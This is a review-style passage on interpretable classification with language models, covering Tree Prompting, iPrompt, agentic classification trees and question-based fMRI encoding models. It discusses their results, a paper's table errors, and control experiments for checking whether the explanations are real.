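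Anyone citing the paper's results should check them against its main table, because several don't agree:

- **GPT-2 XL.** The accuracies of its single tree and boosted trees are identical to those of GPT-2 Medium on all 13 datasets. This is presumably a copying error, and it leaves the real results for GPT-2 XL unknown.
- **GPT-2 Small.** The text gives a rise from 44.3% to 60.5%, whereas the table shows a rise from 45.6% to 66.7%.
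- **The cost of boosting trees.** The text gives a 5.7-fold increase in calls. That is right for GPT-2 Medium, but for GPT-J the increase is 3.6-fold.

Boosted trees beat fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 5 of 10 tasks, which is the result the paper's text reports for Tree Prompting, but a single tree did so on only 3. The table's figures for fine-tuned BERT (82.3%) and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (81.9%) on Emotion, a dataset of tweets, are almost certainly not Emotion scores, because each is exactly the average of the other ten results in its row.

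On the ten valid tasks, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large averages 81.9%, the boosted trees 81.2% and a single tree 79.3%. The fine-tuning results come from *kNN Prompting*, which used only 128 training examples per class. Some of the datasets have tens of thousands of examples, and fine-tuning on all of them would probably have widened its lead over the trees.

### Reading a tree

The 13-dataset results come from few-shot prompts, so the best evidence for accuracy is about trees that people can't easily read.

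Morris and colleagues give an example of a readable tree, built with dynamic prompts on a dataset of film reviews. GPT-4 proposed the questions, and GPT-J answered them. Six of the seven questions ask in slightly different words whether the review praises something, such as the storytelling, the dialogue or the subject matter. The seventh asks whether the review mentions "the use of cell phones as a significant aspect of the movie".

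A reader can easily see that this question is odd, because few film reviews are about phones and mentioning one is weak evidence of whether the critic liked the film. The reader can look up the reviews that reach the node, remove the question, and check whether accuracy drops. This is an advantage of the tree, since a strange rule inside a fine-tuned model would be much harder to find.

But the tree doesn't show why CART chose the question. A few reviews that mention phones may have happened to share a label, or GPT-J may have answered "yes" or "no" based on something unrelated to phones, such as a review's general tone. CART would accept the question in either case, since it considers only how the answers divide the labels. The paper doesn't give the number of reviews at that node or the tree's accuracy. It also doesn't test whether people can use such trees to predict the classifier's behaviour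 or find its mistakes.

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the questions can be taken literally. Morris and colleagues built trees of instruction prompts with one language model and had a different model answer the prompts. GPT-J's average ROC AUC on four datasets was 0.85 with a tree built for it and 0.72 with trees built with each of the four GPT-2 models. The paper points out that the transferred trees still did better than transferred single prompts. But if both models answered each question according to its meaning, changing the model should matter much less. A tree's structure evidently depends on how the model it was built with responds to prompts, as well as on the data.

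### Small datasets and training cost

A tree divides its training data at every split, so prompts lower in the tree are chosen using fewer texts and are more likely to be chosen by luck. Morris and colleagues warn that this can cause overfitting, and they found that boosted trees sometimes did worse than other ensembles when training data were scarce. On CB, which has only 250 training examples, a single tree with GPT-2 Large scored 58.9%, while the greedy ensemble scored 66.1%. Morris and colleagues recommend larger training sets or smaller trees.

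They also acknowledge how much computation training takes. With a fixed pool of prompts, the program can reuse the model's answers throughout the tree. Dynamic prompts prevent most of this reuse, because the model has to run new candidate prompts on all the texts at each node.

### Later trees built with language models

The closest later method is Agentic Classification Tree, or ACT (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025). It uses a language model to write, answer and improve the question at each node. *ACT* doesn't cite Tree Prompting, although the two methods have a lot in common.

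ACT starts each node with a generic question about whether the example belongs to the positive class, without telling the model what the classes are. The model answers the question for every text at the node, and the program computes the Gini impurity. The model then compares the texts it got right with those it got wrong in each branch, describes the differences, and revises the question. After 10 or 20 revisions, ACT keeps the question with the lowest impurity. Tree Prompting's dynamic variant also searches for a question at each node, but it uses iPrompt, which has no step in which a model examines its errors.

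One of their tasks is telling tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis in short descriptions of symptoms. In their worked example, the generic question becomes one about severe symptoms, then one about coughing up blood. The impurity falls only from 0.495 to 0.468, still close to that of an even mixture, so the tree needs more questions to separate the two conditions well.

On this task, trees of depth 4 averaged 72.8% accuracy across four small language models, and GPT-4.1 Mini did best at 82.3%. Asking the models to reason through the diagnosis in a single prompt gave 62.3%. But an ordinary decision tree based on word frequencies reached 78.8%, and fine-tuned BERT reached 90.3%. BERT also beat the ACT average on three of the other four datasets. The exception was IMDB, where ACT scored 95.1% and BERT 90.2%, but a single prompt also reached 94.1% there.

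ACT pays more attention to readability than Tree Prompting did. Grari and colleagues limit each question to two uses of "and" or "or", and in trees of depth 4 a prediction takes about three questions. They also compared the symptoms in ACT's questions with those in medical sources. Five appeared in both, two only in ACT, and four only in the medical sources. This comparison is a useful check on whether the questions make sense, but Grari and colleagues did not test the trees with human readers either.

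*GPTree* (2024) mixes nodes that a language model answers with nodes that use code or clustering, and tests the resulting tree on venture-capital data. In *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025), a language model writes a tree of questions from descriptions of the labels, then uses it to label utterances in conversations. Because the questions come from these descriptions, the tree can't reveal an unexpected pattern in the data the way a search on labelled examples might.

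*Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by having the model estimate the probabilities used in the Gini formula. For example, the model might estimate an 85% probability of diabetes for patients whose glucose level is above 140. Because the tree is built from the model's estimates, someone would still have to check it against data from patients.

Several recent methods use a language model only to build the tree. When *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) needs to improve a tree, it finds the leaf responsible for the most training error and has a model write small programs that might split it. A person can inspect the code and run it, which removes the doubt about how a model interpreted a question. This works best where a program can compute the relevant property, and "praises the storytelling" is hard to put into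 code. (Yes/no questions can also feed a linear model, as in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026).)

For tables of data, *Talking Trees* (2025) uses AI agents to build and revise the tree. Its single trees don't outperform the best black-box models, but experts can give the agents instructions in plain language, for example to take fairness into account. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) also builds trees for tables, using only a few examples, and compares methods by the number of nodes and the purity of the splits. Both are easy to measure, but a short tree can still contain a question like the one about cell phones.

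## Checking whether the result is an explanation, and of what

iPrompt and Tree Prompting both choose prompts because a language model does well with them. A high score is evidence that the wording helps the model, but the wording may still fail to describe the data. The experiments in the iPrompt paper, and later work by some of the same researchers, suggest several ways to find out.

### Reading the prompt as well as its score

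Singh and colleagues ran iPrompt on three sets of film reviews and one of financial news. GPT-J read a text followed by the prompt, then ranked "positive" against "negative" as the next word. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Human-written prompts | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 27.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 47.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 58.9 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
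| SST-2 | 58.4 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 60.9 |
| IMDB | 66.0 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 58.6 |

iPrompt came first on all four. Yet its best prompt for IMDB was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my", and nobody could tell from this that the task is to separate praise from criticism. iPrompt often produces text that resembles the examples in the dataset, in this case a scrap of a review. The best prompt for SST-2 gives a hint about why such scraps work. It reads "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something", and either "positive" or "negative" could plausibly come next. The fragment may simply make the two labels natural continuations, so that the review itself can tip the balance.

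By contrast, human-written prompts such as "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?" describe the task well, but on three of the four datasets GPT-J was less accurate with them than with no prompt. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would reject the correct description and keep a higher-scoring fragment. On IMDB, even AutoPrompt's unreadable strings came within about a point of iPrompt's accuracy.

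Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, had already given reason for caution. They trained several models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 hand-written templates. The models often learned just as fast with irrelevant or misleading templates as with instructive ones, and the choice of answer words mattered more than the template's meaning. However, these models learned from labelled examples, whereas iPrompt scores a prompt without examples and without changing the model's weights. The evidence was mixed for models trained to follow instructions and tested without examples.

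Later models seem to follow the wording better, though not reliably. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2024) asked several newer models yes/no questions on 54 datasets, the same collection on which iPrompt had described the labels instead of the texts. The models were fairly accurate on average, but close to guessing on "Is the input about math research?" They answered "yes" to most of the texts that should have received a "no", which came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry.

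An easy control is to replace the prompt with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If accuracy hardly changes, the meaning of the original prompt was probably not what helped.

### Trying another model

If a prompt works only because of a quirk in one model, it should do worse on others. Singh and colleagues gave the prompts they had found with GPT-J to three other models. Accuracy is again in per cent.

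| Tasks | Model | Correct prompt | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-J | 54.0 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 16.3 |
| | OPT (6.7 billion) | 12.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 8.4 |
| | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 76.1 | 54.4 | 23.2 | 8.5 |
| | GPT-3 | 76.0 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 28.4 |
| Allen NLI | GPT-J | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| | OPT (6.7 billion) | 10.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 31.0 | 14.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
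| | GPT-3 | 37.6 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

The results for GPT-NeoX are the clearest. With the correct prompt, it is much better than GPT-J at the mathematics tasks, but with AutoPrompt's strings its accuracy is only 23.2%, compared with GPT-J's 41.6%. Those strings were evidently tuned to GPT-J, whereas iPrompt's sentences carried over to GPT-NeoX without any loss.

Testing on a stronger model also reveals faults that testing on GPT-J could not. On mathematics, iPrompt's prompts scored 2.5 points below the correct ones with GPT-J, but 13.9 points below with GPT-3, which can make better use of a good description. On Allen NLI, the gap with GPT-3 was 25.9 points. Most of iPrompt's top prompts for those tasks were already wrong, so the gaps probably reflect problems with the search more than problems with transfer. A weak second model is of little use for this check, since OPT did better on mathematics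 with iPrompt's prompts than with the correct ones.

A prompt can pass the test without being an explanation, though. On IMDB, iPrompt's prompts scored 86.6% with GPT-3, compared with 75.6% for human-written ones, and AutoPrompt's fell to 70.0%. One of iPrompt's prompts, "To summarize this review! :", works on both models and beat every human-written IMDB prompt that used the same two labels, but it doesn't mention sentiment.

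### Running the search without the data

A model may produce a plausible explanation because similar phrases are common in its training text. A null run, which repeats the search with the data removed, shows what the model would have written anyway.

Singh and colleagues used one in an experiment on toxic chemicals with Galactica, the model for scientific text. For each of 12 biological targets, such as a particular receptor, they took compounds that were toxic to it and compounds that were toxic to none of the 12. Galactica saw the name of each compound followed by "Yes" or "No". A prompt counted as correct if it contained the letters "tox". The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.83, and the top prompt was correct in 67% of runs. One of the prompts began "Answer yes if the compound is toxic". In 36 null runs, "tox" never appeared. (The preprint, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), *iPrompt*,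 accidentally omits the "not" from the sentence that reports this, which reverses its meaning. The published version corrects it.)

So the word came from the data, but it isn't clear from which part. The null run removed the compound names as well as the labels, and a list of chemical names with yes/no answers might lead a scientific model to generate a prompt about toxicity whatever the answers are. Keeping the names and shuffling the labels would show whether the labels matter. The keyword is also the same for all 12 targets, so a correct prompt doesn't identify what a compound is toxic to.

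The null run matters more in the protein experiments, which were harder. One dataset contrasted 100 proteins tagged "Cytoplasm" with 100 tagged "Membrane", and the other contrasted 100 tagged "RNA-binding" with 100 tagged "ATP-binding". Galactica's input was the raw sequences, which run to hundreds or thousands of amino acids. If the paper's general limit of 128 tokens per example applied here, the input included only the start of many of them.

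| Measure | Cytoplasm or membrane | RNA- or ATP-binding | Null run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Keyword in top 5 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Keyword in top 20 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.23 ± 0.09 |

The ± figures are standard errors over 12 runs. For the first dataset, a relevant keyword was in the top 20 far more often than in the null run, so the search had picked up something real. For the second, the difference in MRR is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.04, which could easily be chance. Galactica produced the keyword in nearly a quarter of the top-20 lists with no proteins, and without that null run, finding it in a third of them might have looked like a modest success.

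Even the better result would be hard to use for discovery. A biologist who didn't already know the answer would have 20 candidate sentences and little reason to pick the right one.

### A brain study with no known answer

The last experiment in the iPrompt paper had no answer to check the result against. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. One person listened to about two hours of autobiographical stories while a scanner recorded activity in tens of thousands of voxels, or small blocks of brain tissue, roughly every two seconds.

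Singh and colleagues fitted a separate model to each voxel to predict its activity from the words in the stories. For each voxel, they listed the 15 words with the highest predicted activity. For the best-predicted voxel, these included "sheet", "cardboard", "copper", "steel", "wire" and "paper". They gave iPrompt 15 reorderings of the list, and it searched for one word to fill the blank in "The following list of words all belong to the same semantic category". Across the 15 best-predicted voxels, the most common answers were material, color, surface, text and fabric.

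To map a category such as "material" across the brain, Singh and colleagues used GPT-J to compute the probability of that word as the label for each of the 10,000 best-predicted voxels. The maps were smooth, in that neighbouring voxels had more similar scores than they would if the values were shuffled, although no step had used the voxels' positions. They conclude that something about the categories is "genuinely captured" in the brain.

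The smoothness of the maps is weak evidence that the labels are right. As they point out, neighbouring voxels are expected to behave alike, partly because nearby tissue is connected and partly because fMRI blurs the signal. Similar signals lead to similar fitted models, which lead to similar word lists, so almost any score computed from the lists would give a smooth map, including average word length. The maps do suggest that the word lists reflect something about the brain, but the "material" map would still be smooth even if "material" were the wrong label. A fairer comparison would be to map categories that iPrompt had not chosen and check whether those maps were less smooth.

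### From one label to many questions

Benara and colleagues gave up on finding a single label for each voxel. They wrote yes/no questions about the text, such as "Does the input mention time?", and had language models answer every question for each ten-word stretch of the stories. If $a_k$ is the answer to question $k$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the model predicts the activity of voxel $v$ as a weighted sum,

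$$\hat{y}_v = \sum_k \theta_{vk}\, a_k.$$

A large weight $\theta_{vk}$ means that the voxel tends to be more active when the answer to question $k$ is yes. The full model also allows for the delay in the blood response. As in Tree Prompting, a language model answers readable questions, but here the answers are inputs to an equation instead of a tree.

GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and the researchers tested the method on three people who had each heard more than 20 hours of stories. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% better than Eng1000, an earlier readable model with 985 word-based features, and 7% worse than the best model built on the internal states of LLaMA, a family of language models. Another table in the paper lists 0.114 for the method and 0.097 for Eng1000, a gain of only 18%. For one of the three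 people, a version with 29 questions also beat Eng1000, by 0.122 to 0.118.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the answers are right. To save computation, the team trained a small model to reproduce all the answers at once. It disagreed with the original answers 11.5% of the time, but the average correlation only fell from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines many questions and stretches of text, so individual errors largely cancel out. That is convenient for prediction, but it also means that a good correlation can hide a fair number of wrong answers, and the readable meaning of the weights depends on those answers. (*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) applies the same idea to text in general, also with a trained model to answer the questions cheaply.)

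In a larger, later study, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) started with 606 questions and kept 35. The resulting model had a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than Eng1000. In tests that included five new people, it beat models built on LLaMA by 12.0% on average. Microsoft's web page about the project, *automated brain explanations*, presents the model's small size as a main attraction, since the whole model fits in one figure that shows the 35 questions, each with a map of its weights.

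This time the researchers compared the maps with several outside sources:

- **Published brain studies.** They found a matching keyword for 27 of the questions in Neurosynth, a database that combines results from many fMRI papers. The average correlation between the maps was 0.17, and 26 of the 27 were positive.
- **Other people.** Each person's maps had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the other two main participants.
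- **New scans.** One person read new stories written to emphasise each question in turn. The average correlation with the original maps was 0.16 across the cortex, and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels.
- **Expert opinion.** Twelve researchers rated how important each question should be. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the model's, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

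These correlations are mostly low, though some loose keyword matches would lower the first one. They are still better evidence than smoothness because a wrong label could fail this test. If the weights for "Does the input mention a specific location?" had nothing to do with locations, they would be unlikely to match the areas that earlier studies linked to places.

A signed review on the site *Open reviews* (2026) accepts most of the results but disputes what they mean. The reviewer asks whether a map of "journey" voxels helps anyone understand the brain, since it leaves open why those voxels respond and what they are doing. There is also a mathematical objection. If $R$ is any rotation of the 35 answers treated as coordinates, then

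$$\theta^{\top} a = (R\theta)^{\top}(Ra),$$

so a model with rotated features makes exactly the same predictions with different weights. The rotated features would be mixtures of questions that nobody could put into words. The 35 questions are therefore a convenient set of coordinates for people, and predictive accuracy cannot show that the brain uses them.

The reviewer also doubts that the questions beat LLaMA. LLaMA did better for one of the three main participants, and for another the questions no longer did better when the comparison covered all voxels instead of a compressed version of the data. LLaMA was also limited to ten words of context. With electrodes on the brain's surface, which record much faster than fMRI, the 35 questions performed poorly until the researchers added features describing the sound. The suggested control is to cut LLaMA's features to 35 in the same way. If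 those features did as well as the questions on small datasets, the questions' advantage there would come from having fewer features, not from their readability.

### Testing an explanation with new text

The new scans in the 2025 study used a method from *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The method starts with a short description of what excites a voxel and tests it on the same person's brain. The iPrompt study ended with such a description and did not test it this way.

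The researchers fit a model that predicts a voxel's activity from a language model's internal states. They find the short phrases with the highest predicted activity, and a language model summarises these as an explanation, such as "food preparation". A language model then writes a story in which each paragraph focuses on one explanation, and the person reads it in the scanner. If the explanation is right, the voxel should be more active during the paragraph about that explanation than during the others.

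Activity rose in 41 of the 51 voxels tested, 17 in each of three people. If the explanations were worthless, roughly half would have risen by chance. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

The scans also ruled out some explanations. In the prefrontal cortex, the team selected small regions whose explanations had looked stable in the earlier analysis. In one person, 47 of 73 regions responded significantly to the matching text, but in another only 21 of 128 did. Without the second experiment, all of these explanations would have looked about equally good.

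Trying another model was useful here too. Antonello and colleagues built two predictive models for each voxel, using different language models, and measured how well they agreed on which phrases should excite it. Voxels with higher agreement responded more strongly in the new scans. Measuring this agreement is an easy way to decide which explanations are worth testing.

An explanation can pass the experiment and still be too narrow or odd. Three brain regions are known to respond to places, and text written for any one of them also excited the other two, so the researchers looked for explanations that would pick out one region at a time. "Location names" worked for the first region and "Unappetizing foods" for the second, the parahippocampal place area, although the latter can hardly be a full account of what that region does. Text written for the third explanation, "Spatial positioning &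 directions", still excited all three. Another voxel was labeled "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think something broader, such as social gatherings, is more likely. They warn that other explanations might be equally valid, and that one phrase will not fully describe a voxel that responds to several unrelated things.

The same kind of test requires far fewer resources for ordinary text. To check the question about cell phones in the film-review tree, for example, someone could write pairs of reviews that differ only in whether they mention a phone. If the model's answer changes only with the mention of a phone, it is at least answering the question as written. Testing whether phones have anything to do with a review being positive would require more labelled reviews.

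### What the answers leave unexplained

All of these methods use a language model's answers without examining how the model arrives at them. If a model answered "yes" to "Does the input mention time?" whenever the input contained a number, the weights for that question would partly reflect numbers, and the map would be mislabeled. Singh and colleagues list this dependence on correct answers and the computation needed to produce them as the two main limitations of the 35-question model.

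In their 2024 paper on rethinking interpretability, Singh and colleagues prioritize explaining datasets and interactive explanation, in which people can ask follow-up questions. They see plain language as the great advantage of language models, since it can express patterns that older methods could not. The first danger they see is hallucination, meaning baseless or incorrect explanations. They argue that the best test of an explanation is whether it helps people do something in a real setting, and that simply asking people to judge explanations is "not particularly useful". By that standard, the PhD students' ratings of iPrompt's prompts are weak evidence.

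They are more reserved about studying a model's internal workings. They accept that it can help audit a model for bias, privacy and safety. But it is hard to scale up, and they consider it infeasible for a person to inspect the units of a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The iPrompt paper adds that such methods have limited ability to produce new descriptions of data.

That last point is fair if the question is about the data, but if it is about the model, there is a good case for examining the model's internals. Rewritten inputs can show that a model confuses time with numbers, but only if someone thinks to try numbers. Examining the internals might reveal a confusion that nobody had thought to test. The reviewer of the 35-question model goes further and objects to calling language models black boxes, because researchers can read every weight and change any part of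 the model to see what happens, which they cannot do with a brain.

The two approaches can also be combined. Benara and colleagues, including Morris and Singh, call interpreting language models "a crucial step" towards dealing with the problems caused by the models' opacity. They suggest that sets of yes/no questions could help describe what a model's internal states represent. Researchers could use the same method as the brain studies, with a model's internal units in place of voxels. Follow-up experiments would be far easier because they would not need a scanner.
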